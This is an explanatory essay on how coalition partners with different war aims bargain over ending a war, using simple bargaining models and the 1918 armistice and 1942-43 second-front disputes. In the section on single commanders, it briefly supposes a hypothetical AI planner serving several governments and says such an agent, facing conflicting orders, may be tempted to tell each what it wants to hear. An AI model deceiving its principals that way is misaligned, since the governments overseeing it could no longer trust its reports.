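# Coalition partners who want different endings to a war

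## What it means for a coalition to end a war

A coalition is two or more states, called partners, fighting the same enemy in the same war, with or without a treaty between them. Coalitions are common. Wolford reports in *The Politics of Military Coalitions* that 40 percent of interstate wars in the past two centuries were multilateral, meaning that more than two states fought in them. He distinguishes coalitions from alliances, in which states make promises about a future war and may or may not keep them. A coalition forms for the crisis at hand, and its partners may never have promised one another anything.

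Partners who agree on the enemy can still disagree about when to stop fighting and on what terms. One government may be content once the enemy has left a disputed province, while its partner wants the enemy's leaders out of office. They can fight the same battles for months, and the difference may have no practical effect until the enemy makes an offer that only one of them would accept.

### Termination conditions, end states and reservation points

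A partner's termination condition is the state of affairs in which it is willing to stop fighting. Armed forces have official terms for something close to this, such as "end state", which NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines as a "statement of conditions that defines an acceptable concluding situation". NATO expects the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, to write that statement for its operations well before any forces deploy. In a reservation to another NATO doctrine publication, Germany declared that it would use "end state" only in the singular and only for the Council's statement, so that no field headquarters could have its own.

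Termination criteria are the more practical tests. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines them as standards, approved by the President or the Secretary of Defense, that a military operation must meet before it can conclude. In NATO's usage, the political level defines the conditions, and the strategic commander plans the handover and the troops' return home around them. Both definitions leave the decision with politicians, but in NATO they are a council of governments rather than one country's officials.

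An end state is what a government aims for, but it may be willing to settle for much less. A partner's reservation point is the worst settlement it would accept rather than fight on. *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, Tuck's paper for a 2015 forum on war history, uses the related idea of a "bargaining space", the range of peace agreements that a belligerent would accept. The reservation point is the bottom of that range. Governments publish their end states but keep their reservation points secret, because an opponent who knew a government's reservation point could refuse to offer anything better.

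### Why two sides stop fighting

Political scientists usually explain how wars end with the bargaining account. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how it displaced an older view, in which a state went to war because it wanted a prize and thought the prize worth the losses. From the mid-1990s, James Fearon, Robert Powell and others reasoned that because war destroys lives and money on both sides, some agreement must exist that both would prefer to fighting it out. They asked why the two sides fail to find it.

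A simple calculation shows where that agreement lies. Let 100 points stand for everything the coalition wants from the enemy, and treat the coalition for now as a single actor. Suppose both sides expect that further fighting would leave the coalition with 50 points and inflict losses worth 10 points on each side. The coalition then expects a net gain of 40 from fighting on, so it should take any offer above 40. The enemy expects to lose 60 in total, so it should be willing to concede anything up to 60. Every settlement between 40 and 60 is better for both than more war. If the coalition grows stronger, the range moves up and the coalition gets better terms, but the range does not disappear. On this account, relative power determines who gets more, but not whether the two sides fight.

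What does keep them fighting, as Lake and Wan set it out, is one of three obstacles:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own plans and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the coalition expects to end up with 80. It will then hold out for 70, the enemy will still offer no more than 60, and neither can talk the other round.
- **Commitment problems.** If one side expects to grow stronger, the other has little reason to trust a bargain that reflects today's balance.
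- **Indivisible issues.** Religious or national attachment to a piece of land can make it hard to split. Many scholars doubt that this is often decisive, because a side payment, something given outside the settlement itself to win consent, can usually make up the difference.

Battles can reduce the first obstacle. Tuck describes fighting as the way both sides learn their relative strength more accurately, and peace should come when their expectations meet. It often comes late because nobody can verify a forecast, and the two sides may measure success differently, so each can honestly believe it is winning. The commitment problem can remain however many battles are fought. In *How Wars End*, Reiter (2010) examines more than twenty cases of decisions to stop or continue fighting, and argues that a state which expects its enemy to break a settlement may refuse limited terms and pursue total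 victory. His cases include Britain's refusal to seek terms from Germany after France fell in 1940.

A known weakness of the account is that it treats a state as a single, rational decision-maker. Lake and Wan name the rationality of decision-makers as its major challenge. One response has been to look at leaders' own incentives. As Tuck points out, a leader who would lose office, or his life, by admitting failure may fight on when his country would do better to stop. A coalition strains the assumption further because one side consists of several governments.

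### Adding a partner

The enemy's limit is still 60, but the coalition now has two partners. Partner A will accept 40 or more, while Partner B demands 70. Whether a deal is possible depends on whose consent it needs and on what B expects to happen if A withdraws.

| Situation | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Most the enemy concedes | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A settles for itself | 40 | not asked | 60 | 40 to 60 |
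| Both must consent | 40 | 70 | 60 | none |
| Both must consent, and B believes A will otherwise leave | 40 | 45 | 60 | 45 to 60 |

If A acts alone, it can make a separate peace, an agreement with the enemy that leaves B out. But if B can veto any settlement, the war goes on, even though A and the enemy both prefer a twenty-point range of terms to fighting.

The last row depends on the outside option, which is what a partner can expect if it leaves the coalition, by making its own peace or by fighting alone. B demands 70 because it assumes that A's army will still be in the field next month. Without A, B can expect only 45. Once B believes that A will leave, it will prefer any offer above 45 to fighting on alone. B's war aims are the same, but its reservation point has fallen because it depended partly on A's strength.

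The threat has to be believable, and it is, because A can expect only 40 from further fighting and would be better off with a separate peace at anything above that. The enemy also has a motive to offer one. A wedge strategy is an attempt to split a coalition through offers or threats aimed at one partner, and a partner with a low reservation point is the natural target.

The table holds the enemy's limit at 60 throughout, which favors the coalition. An enemy that hears A's threat will realize that it may soon face B alone, and may then refuse to concede as much. Suppose it would concede only 40 to B alone. If A carries out its threat, B wants 45, the enemy offers 40, and the two fight on. The threat is effective while A is still in the coalition, and most effective if only B hears it.

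A could also buy B's consent. A settlement at 60 gives A 20 more than its minimum and leaves B 10 short. If the two can trade in a common currency, such as money, weapons or a security guarantee, A can give B 10 and still have 10 more than its minimum. Wolford regards such exchanges as normal in coalitions. Partners expect compensation for the burdens of taking part, which may be direct payments, influence over the spoils, reparations, or a change in the military or bargaining strategy. But A may think its compensation is worth 10 to B when B values it at much less.

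### Where the 40 and the 70 come from

A partner's reservation point is roughly *p* − *c*/*v*, where *p* is the result it expects from fighting on, in points, *c* is the cost of fighting on, and *v* is the value it places on each point. A expects a result of 50, faces a cost of 10 and values each point at 1, so its reservation point is 40. Partners can differ on each term, and on two matters that the formula leaves out.

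Coalition partners have different stakes in a war. A government whose own province is occupied will bear losses that would make an ally from another continent withdraw. In the formula, doubling the stakes, *v*, halves the weight of the cost, which raises 40 to 45. The costs also never fall evenly. Wolford recounts that even on the Western Front in the First World War, Britain and France disagreed over who should supply the effort and take the casualties.

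Differences in stakes and costs are not enough to explain B's demand of 70. Costs cannot be negative, so a partner that shares A's forecast of 50 can never hold out for more than 50, whatever its stakes and costs. If A and B differed only in these ways, they would disagree about how hard to bargain, but both would still accept the 60 that the enemy would concede.

The simplest of these is a more hopeful forecast. At the same cost of 10, B would need to expect 80. Such hopes are sometimes reasonable. In 1762 the Russian empress Elizabeth died and an admirer of Prussia succeeded her, which transformed Frederick the Great's dismal prospects. Tuck cites the episode to show why belligerents in trouble keep fighting in the hope that their luck will change. Two partners reading the same reports can disagree about how likely that is, and no one can prove either wrong until later.

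Expected shares of the gains can have the same effect. If the others have promised one partner a port that the coalition has not yet captured, that partner gets nothing from a ceasefire on the present line, even if the coalition as a whole does well. Its share may lie entirely in the points between 60 and 70, so it may prefer to gamble on those last ten points rather than settle now, even if its forecast is identical to A's.

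Domestic political deadlines, such as elections, parliamentary votes and promised dates for bringing troops home, can make a government hold out for better terms or settle for worse ones. Richard Nixon won office partly on a promise to end the war in Vietnam, then continued it, in Tuck's account, until he could present the settlement as "peace with honour". More often, a government will accept less as a fixed date approaches, and the enemy may know the date too. With most coalition forces due to leave Afghanistan in 2014, the coalition had strong reason to want a settlement before then, while the Taliban had little reason to negotiate until afterwards, when their position would improve. When only one partner has such a date, the minimum it will accept falls month by month while the other partner's stays the same.

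The right remedy depends on which of these lies behind a disagreement. Sharing intelligence may bring partners' forecasts closer together, but it will not help with a partner that is still waiting for its port. Partners also have a reason to misstate the cause. A government that will lose an election if it stops short of its promises is more likely to tell its ally that victory is near than to admit that it is worried about the election.

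### One commander, several governments

Coalitions often create a principal-agent problem by putting their forces under a single commander. The partner governments are the principals, and the commander is the agent who acts on their behalf. A shared planner, a hypothetical AI system that plans a war for several partner governments at once, would be in the same position as the commander.

Principals can instruct an agent jointly, by meeting to try to settle their differences and then sending down one order. NATO's procedure works this way on paper. The Council states the end state, the strategic level turns it into termination criteria, and the commander receives a single set. This keeps the commander out of the dispute, but governments that cannot agree on a precise end state may agree on a vague one, and the commander then has to guess what it means. If A and B each have a veto and stand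 at 40 and 70, they cannot agree on an order to stop, so the existing order to fight stays in force, which favours B even though nobody decided that it should.

The governments can also instruct their commander separately, each through its own channel. A may tell him to halt while B tells him to advance, leaving him to deal with the disagreement. He can try to follow each government's orders for its own troops, but that fails wherever the plan depends on both, such as where B's infantry is advancing with air support from A. He will have to disappoint one of them, and he may be tempted to tell each what it wants to hear.

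Real commands tend to mix the two. NATO's joint procedure still allows national caveats, which are restrictions a government may attach when it replies to a request for rules of engagement. An American general commanding for NATO would work to the Council's termination criteria, but his own country's military dictionary reserves approval of such criteria to the President and the Secretary of Defense. This causes him no difficulty as long as Washington and the Council want the same thing. Once they differ, he needs a stop rule specifying whose order, or how many orders, ends the fighting. Voting and bargaining procedures are ways of setting such a rule.

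### Who can stop, and who can make peace

Any partner can order its own forces to stop, but one government's consent is seldom enough to end a coalition war, because peace requires the agreement of everyone who is still able to fight. In any such war, one government's refusal can therefore be enough to keep the fighting going.

A war may continue after a coalition member tries to leave it. When Italy tried to surrender to the Allies in 1943, Germany was unwilling to let it go, which in Tuck's judgement effectively negated the attempt. German troops were already in the country, and the fighting there lasted until 1945. Western governments faced a milder version of this problem in Iraq. Most of their combat forces had left by 2009, and the war looked finished to them, but Tuck observes that many Iraqis saw the later conflict with the Islamic State as the same war in a different form.

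The words "still able to fight" matter as much as the rest of the rule. In the example, B could go on without A and expect 45, so the war would have continued on a smaller scale after A left. If B had depended on A for ammunition, air cover or money, A's order to its own forces to stop would have stopped B's as well, even if B held a formal veto. Partners do sometimes leave in the middle of a war, and political scientists have counted how often. Whether and how the war continues then depends largely on how much fighting power the remaining partners lose.

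## The armistice of November 1918

In the autumn of 1918 Britain, France and the United States were winning the First World War. McCrae's *Coalition Strategy and the End of the First World War* describes Germany's request for an armistice that October as a shock to Allied leaders, who were planning for complete military victory in 1919. They had promised their publics this, and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had spoken in 1916 of a fight to a "knockout". Yet the fighting on the Western Front stopped about five weeks after the German request. As Wolford pointed out in The Monkey Cage in 2018, the Allies had not conquered German territory, and the German army could still have defended it.

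The partners had different plans for the peace. Britain and France had been fighting since 1914, and the United States joined them in 1917. In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson set out his own program, the Fourteen Points, which included freedom of the seas, the restoration of invaded territory and a league of nations. His European partners had never formally accepted it.

### Germany writes to Wilson

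Germany sent its request for peace talks to Wilson alone. According to the State Department's *List of Papers*, he received it on 6 October through the Swiss legation, and it proposed talks based on his own speeches. The prime ministers of Britain, France and Italy were already meeting, and by 7 October they had proposed armistice terms, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Wilson answered Germany without them on 8 October, asking whether it accepted his terms and would leave the territory it had invaded. On 9 October the three prime ministers warned him in a joint note that a withdrawal would not be enough. In a second note they asked him to send a representative to Europe.

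Lloyd George was furious when he heard on 12 October that Wilson was, in effect, agreeing peace terms on his own. He also feared that Germany would soon stop feeling defeated unless Allied armies invaded it, but the colleagues he called together the next day disagreed.

Wilson and the Germans exchanged two more rounds of notes. He demanded guarantees of the Allies' military superiority and an end to arbitrary rule in Germany, and Berlin replied that its new government had the people's support. On 23 October he finally passed the correspondence to the Allies. His note to Germany that day, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé d'Affaires of Switzerland* (1918), recorded Germany's assurance that it accepted his peace terms without reservation. Britain and France had not agreed to those terms at that point.

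Germany's approach looked like a wedge strategy, and its motive was obvious. Tasker Bliss was the American general at the Supreme War Council, where the coalition's political and military leaders met. He wrote in *General Bliss to the Secretary of War* (1918) that Germany hoped American influence would save it from an unnecessarily humiliating peace.

### What the generals advised

The Spectator (1918) reported that Wilson, in his note of 23 October, would recommend only an armistice that made it impossible for Germany to renew the war. He asked the Allied and American military advisers to draft the terms if they thought such an armistice possible. Ferdinand Foch, the French marshal who commanded the Allied armies in France, called the national commanders together on 25 October. In *General Pershing to Newton D. Baker*, the American commander, Pershing (1918), listed seven conditions and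 reported which of them his British and French colleagues, Douglas Haig and Philippe Pétain, shared.

| Condition | Pershing | Haig | Pétain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany leaves France, Belgium and other occupied territory | yes | yes | yes |
| Germany leaves Alsace-Lorraine and the Allies occupy it | yes | yes | yes |
| The German army withdraws behind the Rhine and the Allies hold bridgeheads | yes | no | yes |
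| American troops and supplies continue to cross the sea freely | yes | no | no |
| Troops from occupied territories return home at once | yes | yes | no |
| Germany gives up its submarines and their bases to a neutral power | yes | no | no |
| Germany returns French and Belgian railroad stock | yes | yes | yes |

Haig wanted mild terms because he expected a hard fight. On 19 October he had advised the British War Cabinet that the Allied armies were not strong enough to finish the war that year. He was too pessimistic. According to a British intelligence paper from the Second World War, reproduced by History Commons, the British had badly underestimated Germany's weakness in August and September 1918.

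Foch gave no definite opinion at the meeting, but he had already sent the prime ministers a confidential proposal. As Bliss understood it, the proposal would have required the Germans to retreat 30 kilometers a day to a line 50 kilometers beyond the Rhine and surrender four bridgeheads. Although these terms were severe, DiDomenico (2017), in *The Rise and Fall of a Coalition*, describes Foch as ready to halt the offensive if he obtained a strong position on the Rhine from which he could quickly resume it.

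Only Pershing wanted to refuse an armistice. On 30 October, before he had fully discussed the matter with Wilson's representative, he urged the Supreme War Council to fight on until Germany surrendered unconditionally. Pershing (1918), in *General Pershing to Adjutant General*, put the Allied advantage on the Western Front at 37 percent and counted more than 300,000 German prisoners in three months. He argued that an armistice would let a beaten army recover, while Allied soldiers would think the war was over and be hard to send back into battle. He added that victorious armies tend to overestimate their enemy. Pershing's cables contradict DiDomenico's account that he supported Haig's moderate terms.

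The generals acted for the coalition's governments, but some of those governments were losing control of them. Bliss complained that the military demands grew with each day's success and were as much political as military. He wanted the soldiers to ask only for Germany's disarmament and to leave everything else to the governments. By 1 November Wilson's representative was reporting that the French and British prime ministers were as moderate "as Foch will permit".

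### House's threat

That representative was Edward House, Wilson's close adviser, who arrived in France in late October. His telegrams are the main American record of the bargaining that followed, but in them he was describing his own successes to Wilson.

The British would not accept freedom of the seas. At a conference in Paris on 29 October, Lloyd George said that it would take away Britain's power of blockade and that he would not make it a condition of peace. *The Special Representative (House) to the Secretary of State* (House, 1918) records House's reply that Wilson might then have to tell Germany that the negotiations were over, and would be free to decide whether the United States should continue to fight for the Allies' principles. His listeners could see that this might lead to a separate peace, though House did not use that term in his telegram. Arthur Balfour, the British foreign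 secretary, answered that the Germans were trying to drive a wedge between Wilson and the Allies and that they must not succeed.

The next morning House learned that Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, was preparing a long list of objections to the Fourteen Points. House told him that if the Allies sent such an answer, Wilson would probably have to tell Congress what Britain, France and Italy were fighting for and let it decide whether the war should go on. Lloyd George and Clemenceau "looked at each other significantly", and Clemenceau dropped his list at once.

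He apparently accepted a short British draft instead. In it, the Allies agreed to make peace on Wilson's terms, with two qualifications. They reserved complete freedom on the question of the seas, and they understood "restoration" to mean that Germany would pay for all the damage done to civilians and their property. By that afternoon the British, French and Italians had virtually adopted it. House noted that they spent nearly all of the same meeting arguing bitterly over whether a British or a French admiral should accept Turkey's surrender.

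Wilson was less flexible than his representative, House. He cabled on 30 October that he could not take part in negotiating a peace that did not include freedom of the seas and a league of nations, and hinted that he might have to make this public. House replied that things were improving, and in his coded cable of 31 October he hoped Wilson would not insist that he use the message.

House reported that the French and Italian leaders would accept whatever the British did, so the outcome depended on Britain. On 3 November Clemenceau said that he accepted the principle of freedom of the seas and asked Lloyd George whether he did. Lloyd George replied that no British prime minister could. He was willing, however, to discuss it "in the light of the new conditions" that the war had created, and House persuaded him to put this assurance in a letter. The British reservation stayed in the answer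 that Wilson would pass to Germany, and House planned to keep the letter private unless publication became necessary.

Clemenceau's essential demand was to occupy the east bank of the Rhine. Lloyd George doubted that it was wise to insist on this. Clemenceau answered that he could not survive in the Chamber of Deputies without it, and gave his word of honor that France would leave once Germany had fulfilled the peace conditions. House was inclined to agree with him. On 4 November the conference approved the terms unanimously. House told Washington to announce complete diplomatic unity, but not to let the report be cabled back to Europe. Germany signed on 11 November, after all its allies had signed armistices.

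### Wolford's argument as a simple model

Britain and France had wanted to remake Germany because they did not trust its rulers to keep a peace, which is the commitment problem of the bargaining account. Conquest would have solved it. Wolford argues that Germany's move to civilian government was a weaker solution because a later regime could reverse it. He thinks the Allies settled for it largely because they were also worried about the United States. They already depended on American money, and if they marched on Berlin they would depend on American troops as well, which would give Wilson more say in the peace. In 1918 they could still claim most of the credit for the victory, which gave them a better chance of keeping their empires and collecting reparations.

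Wolford also uses game theory to explain coalition cooperation and the ending of the war in his 2019 textbook, *The Politics of the First World War*. A simple model based on his argument about the armistice runs as follows:

1. A winning coalition can accept an armistice now or fight on for a more valuable victory.
2. Every partner must agree to the armistice. If one refuses, the war continues.
3. The partners divide the gains according to their strength when the war ends. One of them is growing stronger, so its share will be larger if the war goes on.
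4. Each partner compares its share of the armistice with its later share of the victory, minus the cost of winning it.

The rising partner forces the war to continue when it would gain more from a bigger victory and a bigger share than it would lose in further fighting. Otherwise, it accepts an early end.

The following numbers are illustrative and are not Wolford's. An armistice now is worth 80, and the older partners would get 60 percent of it and the rising partner 40 percent. Victory next year is worth 100, which they would split equally.

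| | Armistice now | Victory next year, at a cost of 10 each | Victory next year, if it costs the rising partner 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older partners | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| Rising partner | 32 | 40 | 30 |

If fighting on costs the older partners and the rising partner 10 each, the older partners prefer the armistice by 48 to 40, but the rising partner prefers to fight on by 40 to 32. Its refusal is enough to keep the war going. If its cost is 20, fighting on is worth only 30 to it, so it accepts the armistice, which is worth 32. It is indifferent at a cost of 18, the difference between half of 100 from fighting on and 40 percent of 80 from the armistice.

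The older partners want to stop only because the split is changing. If they could still count on 60 percent next year, victory would bring them 50 after costs, and they would fight on rather than take 48. The rising partner could promise not to ask for more, but that promise would be hard to keep once its army was the strongest in the field.

The older partners could also offer the rising partner a side payment to accept the armistice. The armistice is worth 8 more to them than fighting on, so the most they would offer is 8. At a cost of 10, the rising partner needs the full 8, which leaves the older partners no better off than if they had fought on. At a cost of 14, it needs only 4, and both sides gain from the deal. At a cost below 10, it needs more than 8, so no payment the older partners would offer is enough.

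### How well the model fits 1918

Archival research supports part of this account. In *1918 revisited*, Stevenson (2005) used German, French and British documents to study why Germany requested a ceasefire and why its enemies granted one. On the Allied side, he stresses diplomatic tensions between Washington, London and Paris, which helped bring about an unexpected and temporary convergence of interests in ending the fighting. The fear of a stronger America that Wolford describes could be one of these tensions, but the term would also cover the quarrels over the blockade and the Rhine.

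There are more direct signs that the partners were thinking about their relative strength. According to *The Road to the Armistice* (2012), Lloyd George did not want the British army to take the leading part in breaking Germany's defenses, because he expected the war to continue into 1919 and wanted Britain to be strong enough at the end to dictate terms to all the belligerents. Pershing was the only one of the three commanders who asked for American troops to keep crossing the Atlantic during the armistice. He may simply have wanted to be ready if the fighting resumed, but his request would also have let the American army keep growing while the others did not. In late October House reported that American correspondents in Paris generally believed the Allies' one definite policy was to take the peace negotiations out of Wilson's hands, but this was press gossip. The prime ministers would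 hardly have told House that they wanted to stop before his country became too powerful, so his telegrams are unlikely to contain proof of it.

An older and simpler explanation is exhaustion. Roads to the Great War (2019), reviewing Bullitt Lowry's book *Armistice 1918*, says that the Allies and the United States wanted to stop the slaughter for as long as was reasonable, and did not set out to dismantle the enemy's regime as they would in the next war. Haig's advice fits this well. Exhaustion is difficult to separate from Wolford's account, because fighting on is harder for a tired army, which can also expect a smaller share next year. Exhaustion alone would suggest that the weariest partners should be the most lenient, but France had suffered terribly, and Clemenceau and Foch still held out for the Rhine, at some risk that Germany would refuse.

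Fear of revolution is a weaker explanation for the coalition's decision to stop fighting. House warned the prime ministers on 30 October that very harsh terms could bring Bolshevism to Germany and endanger their own countries. Clemenceau denied any danger in France, Lloyd George admitted that revolution was possible in England, and both thought that anything could happen in Italy. But the leaders were already prepared to stop, and House was using the warning to argue for milder terms. Clemenceau still kept his demand for the Rhine. Pershing even saw the likely fall of the German government as a reason to keep fighting.

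Wilson is the hardest case for both Wolford's account and the exhaustion explanation. His army was growing, so he was not exhausted, and if his costs were low enough, the model predicts that he would refuse the armistice, as Pershing advised. His decision fits the model if another year of war would have cost the United States a great deal. Bliss's cables suggest that total victory may instead have been worth less to some Americans than the model assumes. If the Allies beat Germany "into the ground", he wrote, Europe would stay armed indefinitely to enforce the peace, and the United States would have to arm as well. In the illustration, suppose the rising partner values victory at 80, the same as the armistice. Half of that is 40, or 30 after costs, so the partner accepts the 32 it gets from the armistice.

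Wilson may also have accepted because House got him a better bargain than the model's fixed 40 percent. House threatened that the United States might stop fighting while its partners went on. The model leaves out this outside option and gives the rising partner only the power to prolong the war. Britain and France could already expect a smaller share of the victory if the Americans fought beside them in 1919. House's threat gave them a second reason to settle, because they might not win at all without the Americans.

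## The second front dispute of 1942 and 1943

In 1918 the partners began arguing about terms when Germany asked for an armistice. In the Second World War they argued for years before Germany surrendered, usually about when to land in France. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, soon pressed Britain to open a second front in the west. The United States entered the war that December. President Franklin Roosevelt told Stalin to expect a landing in 1942, and then Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, gave Stalin dates in 1943. Their armies landed in Normandy in June 1944.

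The date of the landing mattered to the peace because it changed what the Soviet Union could expect from fighting on. The numbers in this example are invented and use the same 100-point scale as before. If its partners land this summer, the Soviet Union expects to finish with 80 and suffer losses worth 15, so it would refuse any German offer below 65. If they wait a year, it expects to finish with only 70 and suffer losses worth 35, so its reservation point falls to 35. It would therefore be tempted by a German offer of 50 only if its partners waited.

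### What each leader wanted and feared

Stalin wanted enough pressure in the west to draw German divisions away from his front. He also wanted his partners to recognize the Soviet frontier of 1941, which took in land he had gained while cooperating with Hitler, but they were unwilling. He greatly feared that Britain would come to terms with Germany and leave him to fight alone. Martin (1976), in *Verhandlungen über separate Friedensschlüsse 1942*, describes how this fear grew after Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, parachuted into Scotland in May 1941. The British kept silent about what Hess had told them, and after the German invasion Moscow suspected a secret bargain. Stalin promptly proposed an agreement that neither country would make a separate peace, and the two governments signed it on 12 July 1941.

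Churchill wanted to land in France only when the landing was likely to succeed. Until then he preferred to fight in the Mediterranean and knock Italy out of the war. Stalin's *Correspondence between the Chairman of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, the Soviet edition of the leaders' letters, includes Churchill's warning that a premature attack could throw away a hundred thousand men without helping Russia. Churchill also worried that the Americans would put the war against Japan first. In May 1943 he told Stalin that he was sailing to Washington partly to discourage "undue bias towards the Pacific".

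Roosevelt wanted the Red Army to stay in the war. If Hitler and Stalin made another pact like that of 1939, the United States would face a hostile bloc across Europe and Asia that it had little prospect of defeating. Martin sees this worry in the talks that American intelligence officers held with German emissaries in Switzerland in the spring of 1943.

### The pledge and the communiqué

The United States proposed a general pledge against separate peace soon after it entered the war, according to ibiblio's *United Nations*, a State Department account. Twenty-six governments, including the Soviet government, joined in the Declaration by United Nations of 1 January 1942. In the official text (govinfo, 1942), each promised "not to make a separate armistice or peace with the enemies". The declaration endorsed some general principles for the postwar world but set no terms for Germany. It also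 left open where each partner would fight, so a government could keep its promise while another did most of the fighting.

At the end of May 1942 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to the White House to ask for a landing that year. According to the notes of the interpreter, Cross, in *Memorandum of Conference Held at the White House*, he called the second front a military problem but a "predominantly political" one. He wanted a force large enough to draw off 40 German divisions. He warned that if the Red Army gave way, Hitler would have Ukraine's food and the oil of the Caucasus, and the Americans and British would eventually have to bear the brunt of a harder war. He said the Soviets would fight on alone if the answer was no, and he did not threaten a separate peace.

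Roosevelt asked his army chief, General George Marshall, whether they could tell Stalin that they were preparing a second front, and Marshall said yes. Roosevelt then went further than Marshall had approved and authorized Molotov to tell Stalin that they expected to form one that year. Marshall later asked Roosevelt to take the date out of the public announcement, but Roosevelt insisted on keeping it, according to *Molotov visits Washington*. The White House (1942) announced on 11 June that the two sides had reached "full understanding" on "the urgent tasks of creating a second front in Europe in 1942".

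An understanding about tasks was not quite a promise to land, but Molotov quoted the sentence to the Supreme Soviet as a statement of great importance. TIME's *world battlefronts strategy all one front* observed that Russia had almost heard what it wanted. The British were more careful. On 10 June they gave Molotov a paper in which they refused to promise anything for 1942 but foresaw an invasion by more than a million men in 1943.

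Historians disagree about Roosevelt's motives. Many Western accounts treat his commitment as sincere and blame its failure on Churchill's opposition and the lack of resources in Britain. Others think he kept the date because even false encouragement would strengthen Soviet resistance. He could have both hoped for the landing and valued the encouragement.

In July 1942 the British refused to attempt a landing in France that year. Roosevelt wanted American soldiers fighting Germans somewhere before the end of the year, so he overruled his military chiefs and agreed to invade French North Africa. Churchill took the news to Moscow in August. The North African campaign absorbed troops, ships and landing craft, which also affected plans for 1943. The partners had planned to have 27 American divisions in Britain by April 1943, but in June Churchill admitted to Stalin that there was only one.

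### Casablanca and the broken date

On 24 January 1943, at the end of a conference with Churchill in Casablanca, Roosevelt announced that the Allies would demand unconditional surrender, meaning that the enemy would have to stop fighting without any promise about what the victors would do next. Martin points out that Churchill had agreed to this demand but that nobody had consulted Stalin. Roosevelt and Churchill's joint message about the conference, which reached Stalin three days later, dealt with military operations and did not mention the demand.

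Even so, the announcement was useful to Stalin because Britain and the United States had publicly ruled out a negotiated peace with Germany at Soviet expense. But it did not reduce the number of German divisions facing the Red Army, and in his reply Stalin asked which operations they were planning, and when. Churchill answered in February that they were preparing to cross the Channel in August, or in September with stronger forces if something delayed them. He added that the timing would depend on the state of the German defenses. Stalin asked for spring or early summer instead. He wrote that the Germans had moved 27 divisions to his front since the Allied advance in Tunisia stalled in late December.

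In May 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt met in Washington and put off the landing until the following spring.

| When Stalin heard | From whom | Landing to expect |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Roosevelt | 1942 |
| June 1942 | Churchill's government | 1943, with no promise for 1942 |
| February 1943 | Churchill, for both | August or September 1943 |
| June 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill | spring 1944 |

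Stalin objected to the delay on 11 June. In the American copy of his message, *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, he also complained that his partners had made the decision without Soviet participation or any attempt at joint discussion. Churchill replied that Britain could best help "by winning battles and not by losing them". On 24 June Stalin quoted his partners' earlier messages at length, but omitted Churchill's sentence about the German defenses. He wrote that the point was no longer his disappointment but preserving Soviet confidence in the allies. He also called their losses insignificant beside those of the Soviet armies. Churchill answered that these reproaches left him unmoved.

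Stalin had treated Churchill's conditional forecast as a promise, and the British ambassador in Moscow thought he had a case. Kerr (1943), in *British Ambassador to Moscow, A. Kerr, to Prime Minister, W. Churchill*, wrote on 1 July that Britain's weakness lay "in our having let him believe we were going to" open the front, rather than in being unable to. He warned that "God knows what tricks he will be up to" if Churchill let Stalin get out of his hands, and urged Churchill to keep writing to Stalin and to keep his confidence, even at considerable sacrifice.

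### Who accepts a surrender

The Allies invaded Sicily in July, and Mussolini fell on the 25th. For the first time, the partners had to decide who would deal with an enemy that wanted to stop fighting. American diplomatic papers published by the Office of the Historian show that the British ambassador gave Molotov both the long and the short draft of the surrender terms in early August. Martin therefore goes too far in writing that the British and Americans did not inform the Soviet leaders of the surrender talks, although Moscow had no part in the negotiations.

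Stalin then received a joint message about the Italian approach, but large parts of it were missing. On 22 August he complained that his partners made agreements between themselves while the Soviet Union was "a third party looking passively on". He proposed a commission of the three powers to handle governments that were deserting Germany. Two days later, after receiving the missing passages, he approved the instructions to the Allied commander, General Dwight Eisenhower, on the ground that they followed from unconditional surrender. He had taken no part in the bargain, but he could judge it against that demand.

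In practice the surrender had conditions. Churchill and Roosevelt told Stalin that they would not bargain with Italy over changing sides, but they allowed Eisenhower's officers to say that the terms would soften according to how much Italy helped against Germany. The Italians accepted largely because they expected an Allied airborne division to land at Rome, which the Allies later called off. An Italian general signed the short military terms on 3 September. In a message dated the same day, Roosevelt and Churchill told Stalin that they assumed Eisenhower could sign for him as well.

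The Soviet Union later obtained a seat on an advisory council for Italy, but American and British commanders controlled the occupation. According to Martin, Moscow saw this as a possible precedent for Germany and was determined to prevent a repeat there. Moscow could also follow the precedent, and when Romania surrendered in 1944, Soviet commanders took control there and gave their Western partners a minor role. The position of each army at the end of the war would decide much of what surrender meant, so the date of the landing in France also affected who would govern Germany.

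### The commitment at Tehran

When the three foreign ministers met in Moscow in October 1943, Britain proposed that their governments immediately tell one another about any peace feeler. The draft, *British Draft of Resolution on Peace Feelers From Enemy Countries* (Office of the Historian), covered approaches from private individuals as well as governments and required the three governments to consult before responding. It closed a gap in the 1942 pledge, which had forbidden a separate peace but not secret talks about one.

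Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Tehran from 28 November to 1 December. Stalin was still angry with Churchill. A memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Tehran Conference (EUREKA)* (1943) describes him as "industrious in his attacks" on the prime minister at dinner on the second evening. But by the end of the conference, Roosevelt and Churchill had committed to landing in France in May 1944, and Stalin had promised a Soviet offensive at about the same time. He asked who would command the landing, because he doubted it would happen until one man was responsible for it. Roosevelt chose Eisenhower within days.

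The Western partners now had their own reasons to stop delaying. The German offensive at Kursk had failed in July, and the Red Army was advancing and might reach Germany before Britain and the United States had an army in France.

### Were the peace feelers real?

Martin describes a series of Soviet approaches in Stockholm, the main place where Germans met people who claimed to speak for Moscow. On 11 December 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, the German official Peter Kleist received an offer of peace on the frontiers of 1939. In June 1943, after a renewed offer on the same terms, a senior Soviet official waited in vain for a German negotiator. In September the Soviets proposed talks with their former ambassador in Berlin, but now they wanted the frontiers of 1914, when Russia had ruled much of Poland. Berlin did not take up any of these offers.

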